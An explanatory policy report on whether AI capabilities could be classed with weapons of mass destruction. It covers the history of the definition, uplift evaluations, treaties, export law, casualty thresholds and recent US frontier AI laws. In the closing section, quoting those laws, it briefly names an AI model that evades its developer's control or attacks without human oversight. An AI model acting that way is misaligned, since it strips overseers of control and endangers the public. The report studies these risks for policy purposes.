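# Criteria for classing an AI capability with weapons of mass destruction

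## How weapons of mass destruction were defined, and what AI capability tests measure

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. States control all four kinds more strictly than guns, tanks and ordinary bombs, using different combinations of treaties, criminal laws, export rules and inspections. The combination that applies to one class of technology is called its control regime.

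AI models became relevant to weapons of mass destruction because they can answer advanced questions in biology and chemistry, and can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In May 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This comparison has no legal force. In this report, an AI capability would belong in a mass-destruction class only if it warranted controls of the kind that states apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To judge whether any capability does, one has to know how those weapons came to be classed this way.

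### From a declaration to a definition

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, used it in 1937 with the wars in Spain and China in mind, when the weapons that horrified the public were aircraft dropping conventional explosives on towns. The modern meaning dates from 15 November 1945, when President Harry Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King.

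The transcript at the Truman Library (1945) gives the three leaders' reasons for treating atomic energy as a special case. They wrote that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They added that military use depended largely on the same methods and processes as industrial use, so they would share basic science but withhold detailed industrial information until enforceable safeguards existed. They also raised the possible development of "other weapons, or of new methods of warfare" that might threaten civilisation as gravely. They asked for a United Nations commission to propose eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction".

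Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research, later said that he had drafted the declaration, and he wanted those last words to cover biological weapons, which no attack like Hiroshima had brought to public attention. The category was therefore open-ended from the start. The General Assembly adopted the formula almost unchanged in its first resolution, which set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

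In February 1947 the Security Council created a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, and barred it from matters that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. The UN then needed a precise definition of weapons of mass destruction to decide which weapons each commission would handle. A US State Department paper from that year traces the separation of the two commissions' subjects through successive UN resolutions.

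The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction on 12 August 1948 to specify what it would not deal with. *Projet pour le deuxième rapport sur les travaux accomplis* (1948), the French draft of its report to the Security Council, covers the thirteen months ending that day. *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, restates the definition in English. The definition lists atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also includes weapons "developed in the future" if their characteristics are "comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or another listed weapon. This future-weapons clause is the only part of the definition that could cover a technology unknown in 1948.

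The Soviet Union voted against the resolution, possibly because it wanted a single agreement covering all armaments and the definition separated them. The minutes of the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and fifty-fifth meeting* (1948), held in Paris in October, cover a debate on a Soviet proposal to prohibit the atomic weapon and, in the same measure, cut the armaments and armed forces of the Security Council's permanent members by a third. But that debate took place two months after the vote, in another body, so the proposal is at best indirect evidence of the Soviet Union's reasons.

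### Definition by list and definition by effect

The 1948 text defines the class both by list and by effect. A list names the members of the class, so nerve gas is included because it is a lethal chemical weapon, and nobody has to measure how much harm it does. A definition by effect includes anything that meets a stated condition, whatever it is made of. Lists are easy to apply but go out of date. Defining the class by effect avoids that problem, but someone has to measure the effects and decide how much is enough.

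The future-weapons clause doesn't settle how destructive a new weapon must be. It requires effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb "or" the other listed weapons, which differ enormously in how many people they can kill. Hardly anything could qualify if a new weapon had to match an atomic explosion, but the bar is far lower if it need only match a lethal chemical weapon. The text supports either reading. The clause also covers only future weapons, so conventional weapons already in arsenals when the commission voted in 1948 stay outside the definition, however destructive they are. Incendiary bombs are excluded for this reason, though they had burned much of Tokyo in March 1945. The listed weapons are included without having to pass any test of destructive effect.

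States returned to the clause in 1977, when the UN General Assembly debated new types of WMD. The committee report on the Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1977) records two competing drafts and their sponsors. East Germany, Hungary and the Soviet Union asked for negotiations on a general treaty that would ban new types in advance, with agreements on particular weapons where necessary. Ten countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Sweden, preferred to consider agreements on specific weapons as these were identified. In their draft, they also reaffirmed the 1948 definition and recognised that new weapons might be based on scientific principles quite different from those of the weapons already named.

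The committee passed both drafts with no votes against. The Soviet-backed text received 87 votes, with 28 abstentions, including those of the United States, Britain and France. The text with the definition received 80 votes, with 35 abstentions, including the Soviet Union's. On 12 December 1977 the full UN General Assembly adopted the text with the definition as Resolution 32/84 B, by 102 votes to 1, with 28 abstentions.

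That vote is good evidence, and the best there is, that states in general accept the 1948 wording, although the Soviet Union moved only from opposition to abstention. The Assembly did not settle how to apply the clause. It asked the disarmament conference in Geneva to keep new weapons under review and to consider whether agreements on them were desirable, but it gave no one the power to officially designate an invention as a weapon of mass destruction.

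### Fifty definitions in six families

By the time national governments wrote their own definitions, the term had also become political. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) describes how an obscure term used by arms control specialists became a political tag "laden with moral condemnation". Enemark counted 31 uses of "WMD" in President Clinton's 1998 National Security Strategy and 24 in President Bush's 2002 strategy. Because the label condemns a thing as well as classifying it, officials have a motive to apply it too broadly, and others have a motive to resist.

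In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012), W. Seth Carus, a scholar at the National Defense University in Washington, collected more than 50 official definitions and sorted them into six families, each of which has a characteristic fault.

- Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is the old military trio, and it drops radiological weapons, which the 1948 definition names.
- CBRN weapons. Restoring the radiological kind brings the list close to that of 1948, but every member now counts regardless of the damage it can do. A vial of poison that could kill one person has the same status as a warhead.
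- CBRN weapons and high explosives. American criminal law takes this line and includes bombs, grenades and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant. Prosecutors could therefore charge Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the two Boston Marathon bombers of 2013, with using a weapon of mass destruction, although his bombs were pressure cookers. On this definition most of the ordinary munitions of any army qualify.
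- CBRN weapons capable of mass destruction or mass casualties. The US military has used a definition of this type. It removes the vial of poison but supplies no number for "mass", and one and the same agent may fall inside or outside depending on the quantity and the place of release.
- Any weapon capable of mass destruction or mass casualties, whether CBRN or not. The number is still missing, and with no list to fall back on, a large enough conventional air raid qualifies. The boundary that the commission drew in 1948 disappears.
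- Weapons of mass destruction or mass effect, where the effect may be disruption, as in a cyber attack. Here physical destruction is no longer required. A long failure of the banking system might count, and it is hard to say what serious attack on a modern economy would not.

Definitions that list weapons show which ones count but give no reason for including them. Those based on effect give a reason but don't specify how large the effect must be. Carus favoured staying close to the 1948 definition, which diplomats already share. It has both faults in a milder form, because it lists the known weapons and is vague only about new ones.

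No list of weapons of mass destruction includes AI capabilities, so the case for classing one with them has to rest on its effects. A cyber capability would qualify most easily under the broadest family of definitions, where disruption is enough, but qualifying there would tell us least because those definitions cover so much else. A capability in biology differs because biological weapons are already listed. A model that explains how to make one is not itself a biological weapon, though, so the question is how much the explanation helps someone make one.

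### What the tests of AI models measure

AI developers and government institutes try to measure that kind of contribution. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or can help a person do. The cheapest form is a set of questions with known answers, on which testers compare the model's score with that of human specialists. In cyber security, testers more often give the model a practical task, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets. In the most expensive form, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, only one of which can use the model, and give both groups the same work.

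The result of this last design is called uplift: the improvement in a person's performance that the model adds over what public tools alone allow. If $P_1$ is the share of people who complete the task with the model and public tools, and $P_0$ the share who complete it with public tools only, then

$$\text{uplift} = P_1 - P_0 .$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 beginners finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 20 of another 100 finish it with a search engine and the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, and the success rate has doubled. If the numbers were 60 and 70, the uplift would still be 10 points, but the success rate would have risen by only a sixth. A report that gives only the percentage-point gain or only the relative gain can make the same model look alarming or harmless. Even if the model made no difference, groups of 100 would show a gap as large as the one between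 10 and 20 about one time in twenty by chance. With groups of 20, the same percentages would be very weak evidence that the model helped.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Public tools once meant search engines and textbooks, but they now include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If the comparison group may use last year's open-weight model, this year's new one can show a small uplift even though the ability available to everyone has grown a great deal. The volunteers' expertise also matters, because a model that greatly helps beginners but hardly helps trained virologists poses a different danger from one that does the reverse.

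For safety and legal reasons, testers use harmless substitutes instead of having volunteers make weapons. These include working with a benign organism, writing a plan that experts grade, or answering a question about a laboratory fault. The results measure performance on the substitute. Whether someone could make a working weapon has to be inferred, and the strength of that inference depends on how much of the real difficulty the substitute contains.

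Developers act on these results through safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of capability to safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The company sets it in advance so that commercial pressure at the time of release has less influence on the decision. A typical threshold for CBRN weapons is the point at which a model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training to make one. When a model crosses it, the company usually has to block dangerous requests more thoroughly and better protect the model's parameters against theft. Some frameworks also provide for withholding a model until the safeguards are ready.

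When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. That standard is reasonable for a precaution the company can later relax, but it would be strange for a legal category, where membership may bring criminal penalties and where, since 1948, the stated condition for including new weapons has been a destructive effect comparable to that of the listed ones.

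An AI evaluation measures how often a model succeeds at a task, while the 1948 definition concerns the destruction a weapon can cause. Destruction may not have been the deciding criterion, however. The leaders who met in 1945 gave other reasons for their alarm, including that no country could keep the bomb to itself, and writers on WMD have since suggested more. Four properties that may have put a technology in the category should be checked against the historical record: the scale of the harm, whether anyone can undo it, how hard it is to find out who caused it, and how easily people can obtain the means. A further question is whether a test of an AI model can detect these properties.

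## What the law attaches to the category, and where an AI model could fit

No treaty bans weapons of mass destruction as such. States have banned biological weapons in one convention and chemical weapons in another, and a third treaty limits who may hold nuclear weapons. They have never agreed on a disarmament treaty for radiological weapons. If states agreed to call an AI capability a weapon of mass destruction, the name alone would therefore create few legal duties. The existing duties come from the treaties on particular weapons, a Security Council resolution on terrorists, and national criminal and export law.

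### What states have promised one another

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III also forbids transferring them "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorist groups as well as foreign armies.

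The convention's ban on helping others is narrower. In the treaty text reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *BTWC Text*, members promise not to help any "State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire such weapons, a list that omits private persons. The UN's summary, UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, uses "anyone" instead, which is wider than the treaty. Article IV partly fills the gap by requiring each member to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities. A government that coached a terrorist without handing anything over would have a defence based on the wording of the assistance clause, but a much weaker one under Article IV.

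The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has no such gap. In Article I, reproduced in *CWC Treaty* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, members promise never to assist, encourage or induce "in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. The same kind of advice could thus breach the chemical convention but fall outside the matching clause of the biological one. Both conventions bind states, however, so a company has duties under them only where a national legislature has passed laws to carry them out.

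The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 classes five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any state without them make one. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them, and they accept international inspection of their nuclear material. The five must negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but they may keep their weapons in the meantime. Nuclear weapons therefore have the largest effects but the most permissive of the three treaties, which counts against any simple link between the scale of harm and the strictness of the rules.

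Two other treaties do use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from putting into orbit objects carrying nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans such weapons, and installations for launching or storing them, from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the space treaty doesn't define the term and that people commonly take it to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If governments agreed that some AI capability belonged with these, the two treaties would bar them from placing it in orbit or on the seabed, but not from building it, selling it or using it on land.

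### Purpose as the test of a weapon

Many materials used in chemical and biological weapons also have peaceful uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but the German army also used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes. Banning the substances would disrupt waterworks and hospitals, so the conventions on chemical and biological weapons base their prohibitions on the owner's purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

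The definition published by the OPCW, which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons except when they are intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test for microbes and toxins. A tonne of chlorine at a waterworks therefore becomes a chemical weapon if a militia acquires it to fill shells.

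The criterion also covers substances that nobody has yet made. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) describes an experiment by the drug developer Collaborations Pharmaceuticals with a Swiss federal laboratory and King's College London. The researchers took a model that designs drugs with low toxicity and had it look for high toxicity instead. It proposed 40,000 molecules, most of them previously unidentified, and predicted that some would be more toxic than the nerve agent the search had started from. Anyone who made one of those molecules in order to kill people would have made a chemical weapon, even if the molecule appeared on no list. A file of molecular structures is not itself a chemical weapon, because it contains no chemical.

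The criterion applies to chemicals, microbes and toxins, so its wording does not cover AI models, although they are at least as dual-use as chlorine. It would also be harder to apply to them in practice. When an owner lies about a chemical's purpose, an inspector can still compare its type and quantity with the business it is supposed to serve. With a question typed into a chatbot, there is much less to check. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chapter on chemical weapons for Reinhold and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants to spray pesticide with the greatest effect and the least chemical. The user may be a farmer or a terrorist, and Blum sees no clear way for an AI system to find out which.

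### Rules for people who act without a state

On 28 April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which deals with people or groups who act without a state's lawful authority (non-state actors). Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the resolution binds every UN member but does not authorise the use of force, so its effect depends largely on whether states carry it out. The Council set up a committee to monitor compliance for at most two years, but according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the committee's mandate now runs to 30 November 2032.

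The resolution forbids states to give any support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime to attempt this, or to assist, finance or act as an accomplice in an attempt. They must secure "related materials" through physical protection, border checks and export controls. These duties do not cover radiological weapons, although the 1948 definition includes them.

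Two definitions in the resolution matter for AI. "Means of delivery" are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver one of the three kinds of weapon and are "specially designed for such use". "Related materials" are substances, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that are covered by a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list. A state can therefore bring a new technology within "related materials" by adding it to its own list, without waiting for other states to amend a treaty.

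In American criminal law, the weapons charge against the Boston Marathon bomber Dzhokhar Tsarnaev came under section 2332a of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which punishes anyone who, without lawful authority, uses a weapon of mass destruction, or threatens, attempts or conspires to use one. The penalty is any term of years or life, and a court may impose death if someone dies. The definition covers four groups of weapons:

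- destructive devices, a term that includes bombs and grenades;
- weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals;
- weapons involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector (a carrier of disease);
- weapons designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

The section Congress passed in 1994 used the terms "poison gas" and "a disease organism", and later amendments replaced both with the broader wording on chemicals and biological agents. OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 2332A* counts 132 court decisions that apply the section and names *United States v. McVeigh* (1998) as the leading case. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a truck bomb.

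Other American statutes punish making or possessing biological and chemical weapons. Section 842(p) of Title 18 comes closer to what a chatbot does, because it forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or spreading information on how to make one. It applies if the person providing the information intends it to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

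### Five legal places for a model

People sorted the roles AI might play in mass destruction before anyone matched them to legal texts. Nichols (2018), in *The Future of Destruction*, named three: AI as the weapon itself, AI that controls a weapon such as a missile, and AI that designs a weapon. His examples of AI as a weapon included a program that finds the best way into a computer system and another that spreads falsehoods on social media. Few governments would call either a weapon of mass destruction, and Nichols thought it was very much an open question whether AI could be one.

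A shorter scheme became better known in 2024. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, warns of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks from advanced AI. Its executive summary defines neither term and states that the views are not the department's. According to TIME, the report was meant to inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks that one of the department's bureaus monitors.

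TIME quotes a passage from the body of the report on systems that could "design and even execute catastrophic biological, chemical, or cyber attacks". *On the Gladstone Report*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the same danger as AI that could become akin to weapons of mass destruction or enable them. The natural reading is that enabling AI helps people obtain or use a weapon already listed as a WMD, while WMD-like AI does comparable harm directly, for instance through a cyber attack.

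That difference affects how much new law a government would need. Existing rules on assistance and technology cover things that help people make listed weapons. The only provision for a new kind of weapon is the future-weapons clause of 1948, which no official has the power to apply. Harris and colleagues proposed a new licensing agency, new criminal and civil liability, and an international control regime for the AI supply chain, and did not rely on that clause.

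Read together, the treaties, Resolution 1540 and export law leave five places where a model might go.

| Legal place | What a model would have to be |
|---|---|
| The weapon itself | A nuclear explosive, a radioactive weapon, a toxic chemical, microbe or toxin held for a hostile purpose, or a new weapon of comparable destructive effect |
| Means of delivery | An unmanned system specially designed to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon |
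| Related material or technology | Something usable in making or using such a weapon that a treaty, an arrangement or a national control list covers |
| Unlawful assistance | Help that a person, company or state gives to a forbidden activity, in criminal law usually with knowledge or intent |
| Ordinary dual-use item | A product with civilian uses that exporters may sell abroad, subject to any licence its type, buyer or end use requires |

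*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for treating AI as a weapon, on the grounds that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) regulates weapons for their effects and how armies use them, whatever their material form. The paper relies mainly on Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare.

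This is a good argument that a weapon need not be a physical object, but it does not put a model in the mass-destruction class. An Article 36 review determines whether a state may lawfully use a weapon, and a weapon that passes remains an ordinary one. In the compendium by Reinhold and colleagues, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan writes that, on the prevailing view, the duty to conduct a review binds only states that have joined the protocol, and that commentators disagree over whether it covers software that merely supports military decisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention still requires a toxic chemical, however severe a weapon's effects.

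Few models would count as means of delivery. Software that steers a drone built to spray a chemical agent could be part of a delivery system, but a general-purpose model that could steer many kinds of drone would not be "specially designed" to deliver such an agent.

### Software under export law

One objection to the technology category is that controls built for physical objects may seem useless against software, which has no weight and which anyone can copy. VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), a guide for diplomats from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, notes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally relied on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. Governments can guard a centrifuge or count drums of a chemical.

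Export law already covers software. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) explain in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that an "item" in this field means a good, software or technology. Control lists use technical parameters to define the items that need a licence. Exporters may also need one for unlisted items if the end use or the buyer is suspect. These duties fall on universities and research institutes as well as companies. Smith and colleagues trace the controls on biological items to Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention and to Resolution 1540, and report that transfers of controlled software and technology have grown with the biotechnology industry.

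Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models to its export control list, but it abandoned that rule in May. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

Publication is a harder problem for export controls than a model's lack of physical form. Export rules commonly exempt software and technology that anyone may freely obtain, and the American rule of January 2025 exempted open-weight models. A licensing officer can stop a shipment to a named buyer but can't do the same when a model is posted for public download. Removing the exemption would raise constitutional questions in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First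 Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether that protection extends to model weights.

### Three cases

Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that general-purpose systems can give detailed instructions, simplify technical procedures and help correct laboratory errors, and that the safeguards against such use have improved but remain imperfect. The assistance rules look like the closest fit, because the chatbot provides advice and is neither the weapon nor the means of delivering it.

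A 2018 German case that Blum recounts shows where the law on accomplices would fail to cover help from an AI model. A supporter of Islamic State with no scientific training produced small amounts of a plant toxin, using instructions that contacts in Tunisia sent him through a messaging platform. He was in custody before he could attack anyone. Resolution 1540 requires states to punish people who knowingly give such help as accomplices. Blum notes that an AI system trained on internet data could in principle have given similar instructions. If it had, the man's crime would have been the same, but there would have been no accomplice to charge. A program is not a person in criminal law, and a company that tries to block such requests does not know of this one or want it to succeed. This would change if employees read the conversation, understood it and let it continue.

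Export law might still apply to the chatbot's answers. An answer containing technical know-how covered by a control list could count as controlled technology if it went to a user abroad. The model itself would remain an ordinary dual-use item.

In the second case, a university laboratory builds a biological design tool, a model that proposes new proteins or genetic sequences, and posts its parameters online. The tool fits the wording of Resolution 1540 better than a chatbot does, because it could directly help with "design". But the resolution reaches it only if a treaty, arrangement or control list covers it, and the Biological Weapons Convention does little to meet that condition. The Convention's transfer ban applies to agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, but the equipment has to be designed to use an agent for hostile purposes, not to invent one. Even a tool commissioned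 by a state's weapons scientists would probably fall outside that wording, although the state would be breaking the separate ban on developing biological weapons.

A government could close part of this gap by putting biological design tools on its national control list. This is probably the easiest way to bring most models into a legal class connected with weapons of mass destruction, since it requires neither a new treaty nor a finding that the model is a weapon. Unless the government also narrowed the usual exemption for published software, the university could still post its tool, and the listing would mainly affect tools that developers sell or share privately.

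In the third case, someone instructs an AI agent, a model that carries out actions on computers by itself, to break into a water plant and shut it down. This is the closest of the three cases to "WMD-like" AI because the model does the damage directly. But section 2332a would probably not apply, because software is not a bomb or a similar device, and a shutdown does not release toxic chemicals or radiation or use a biological agent as a weapon. If the attacker meant to poison the plant's customers with its treatment chemicals, a prosecutor could argue that the operation was a weapon intended to kill through toxic chemicals. A court would then have to decide whether code and someone else's equipment can together be a "weapon".

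The biological convention does not cover a shutdown either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a student and early-career competition, proposes widening the convention to include infrastructure harm and "cyber-biothreats". Under the 1948 clause, the plant's shutdown would matter only if its destructive effect were comparable to that of a listed weapon, and the loss of one town's water for a day would hardly qualify.

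The main US computer crime statute already allows a life sentence for an intruder who knowingly or recklessly causes death by damaging a computer system. But that statute, like section 2332a, applies only once someone has carried out an attack, or attempted or conspired to do so. Neither requires the agent's owner to secure it beforehand, whereas Resolution 1540 requires states to secure nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

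## Scale: how many deaths or how much damage

The 1948 definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so anyone who wants to classify a new weapon as a WMD under its clause on future weapons has to choose a threshold.

### Thresholds of 25, 100 and 1,000

Researchers and officials have since proposed several thresholds for mass casualties. The lowest of the better-known ones is 25 deaths. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, used 100 deaths in 1978. The US Department of Health and Human Services has used 1,000 casualties, including the injured.

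Two attacks from 1995 show how much the choice of threshold matters. The Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people and injured several hundred more, so it meets the thresholds of 25 and 100 deaths but not that of 1,000 casualties. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending over 5,000 to hospital. That attack meets neither death threshold, and it meets the casualty threshold only if enough of those who sought treatment count as casualties. The 1948 list includes nerve agents but not truck bombs, so a threshold of 25 or 100 deaths contradicts it in both cases.

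Jenkins's figure marked out something unusual in the 1970s, when terrorists seldom killed 100 people at once, but it no longer does. Johnston's public list of the deadliest terrorist attacks includes at least eight that killed between 182 and 189 people, among them bombings in Iraq, a Boko Haram raid on the Nigerian town of Baga and the 2021 attack at Kabul airport. None of the eight involved a CBRN weapon. Raising the threshold to 1,000 casualties would exclude most such attacks, but it would also exclude nearly every attack in which terrorists have used a listed weapon. It would still include the September 2001 hijackings, which killed almost 3,000 people.

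### Casualties divided by area

The Mass Destruction Index was an attempt to do better than a plain count. It divides the casualties of an attack, $C$, by the area affected, $A$:

$$\text{index} = \frac{C}{A}$$

On the index, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima scores 34, a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv scores 47, and the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 scores 63. Its creators distrusted it, and these scores are reason enough for distrust, since they rank a suicide bombing above the atomic bomb, which gave the category its modern meaning.

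Because the index divides casualties by area, it can rank a small attack above a much larger one. A bomber who injures or kills 50 people within a thousandth of a square kilometre causes 50,000 casualties per square kilometre. A weapon that harms 100,000 people across ten square kilometres causes only 10,000 per square kilometre. The first attack scores five times as high, although the second harmed 2,000 times as many people. The index also depends on how crowded the target was, so the same bomb would score high in a market and close to zero in a field.

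Tokyo's ranking above Hiroshima is also uncertain. Figures that the US Strategic Bombing Survey published in 1946 work out to roughly 30,000 casualties per square mile destroyed in Hiroshima and 12,000 in Tokyo, which reverses the order. Casualty estimates for both cities vary widely, as do judgements about where the affected area ends.

Dividing casualties by area also ignores how much effort an attack took. The survey counted 279 bombers over Tokyo, which attacked for several hours while the defenders could hear them coming and try to shoot them down. At Hiroshima a single aircraft dropped the bomb. The survey's figures come to fewer than 700 casualties per bomber in Tokyo and about 140,000 for the one at Hiroshima. Since the 1948 definition concerns the effect of a weapon, a count per weapon is closer to its wording than a count per square mile, and it ranks the atomic bomb far above conventional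 bombing, as one would expect. A count per weapon would be hard to apply to AI, because anyone who has a model's parameters can run thousands of copies, and it is unclear whether those copies are one weapon or thousands.

### Four choices hidden in one word

People who dispute the right number often have an unstated disagreement about what to count. Anyone who sets a threshold of scale makes at least four choices, knowingly or not.

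*Deaths or casualties.* The sarin attack in Tokyo looks minor if measured by deaths but enormous if measured by casualties. Hospitals have good reason to count the injured, who need beds. But "casualty" can cover anything from a lost limb to a night under observation, so a threshold in casualties needs a rule on how badly hurt a person must be. Johnston's list gives deaths and injuries separately, and the ratio between them varies a great deal. The 2004 bombings at Karbala and Kadhimiya in Iraq killed 188 people and injured 652, while the raid on Baga killed 187 and injured 77. The death tolls are nearly equal, but the bombings caused more than three times as many casualties, counting the dead and injured together.

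A threshold can count deaths per event or per year. A yearly count would include road traffic and fentanyl, which has killed tens of thousands of Americans a year through separate overdoses. Counting per event excludes both, but requires a rule for where an event ends. An epidemic that starts from one release and lasts eight months is presumably one event. But if a chatbot helps 30 unconnected people who each kill ten, the total is 300 deaths and no single attack comes near a threshold of 50. A widely used model could plausibly do harm in this way, and none of it would count under a per-event threshold.

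*Possible or realised harm.* No state has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war, but it is considered a major weapon because of the harm it could do. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and governments worry about anthrax because a larger release could kill many more. Judging by possible harm makes sense for weapons whose worst use lies in the future, but the result depends on the scenario. An analyst who assumes a skilled attacker, ideal weather and no medical response can find that almost any listed agent exceeds almost any threshold. Realised harm is much easier to verify, but it can be measured only after it is too late to prevent.

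Counting knock-on harm as well as direct harm makes radiological and cyber attacks look much larger, but it barely changes the ranking of nuclear weapons because their direct effects are already so great. A radiological weapon would probably kill few people through radiation, and most of its cost would come from evacuating a district and cleaning it up. A cyber attack that cuts power kills hardly anyone directly, but patients on ventilators may die if the power cut outlasts the hospital's generators.

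A threshold of "100" alone could mean 100 deaths from the worst plausible attack or 100 injuries that have already happened. American legislators who wrote AI laws in 2025 and 2026 made most of these choices explicitly.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Three American states have adopted a figure for catastrophic harm from AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the amendment that the governor signed this year is its final version, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as virtually identical to the other two.

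All three laws concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also do at least one of the following in the incident:

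- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these conditions almost word for word.

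The laws count deaths and serious injuries together. Thirty deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough, and so would 51 serious injuries with no deaths. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens by describing catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", but gives the correct definition a page later. The actual standard is much easier to meet. It is also less precise than it looks, because California's list of definitions includes "property" and "deploy" but not "serious injury".

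The laws require all the harm to arise from a single incident, and they cover possible harm, so a developer has to consider a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Separate reporting rules cover harm that has occurred, and the threshold of 50 mostly doesn't apply to them. One death or injury is enough to require a report if it results from the theft of a frontier model's parameters or from a developer losing control of a model. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

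The definition covers only some knock-on harm. A model need only contribute materially to the harm, so the harm can count even if a human attacker carries it out. Property includes intangible property, which presumably covers data and may cover cryptocurrency. But New York's law excludes any fall in the value of shares, and the committee's analysis lists the same exemption in California. Without it, a fall in share prices after an AI accident could count as a catastrophe. Much of the cost of a large cyber attack is lost business, which made up a good part of the estimated $10 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack. It is unclear from the definition whether lost business counts as lost property.

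The requirement about what the model does matters as much as the numerical thresholds. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to plan a billion-dollar cyber attack and supervised it at each step, the attack would fall outside the second item on the list because there would be meaningful human oversight. The laws have no such condition for CBRN weapons, but they do exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook in its defense, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. Uplift studies that let the comparison group use last year's open-weight model have a different baseline, so they may find little uplift even where a risk would still count under the law.

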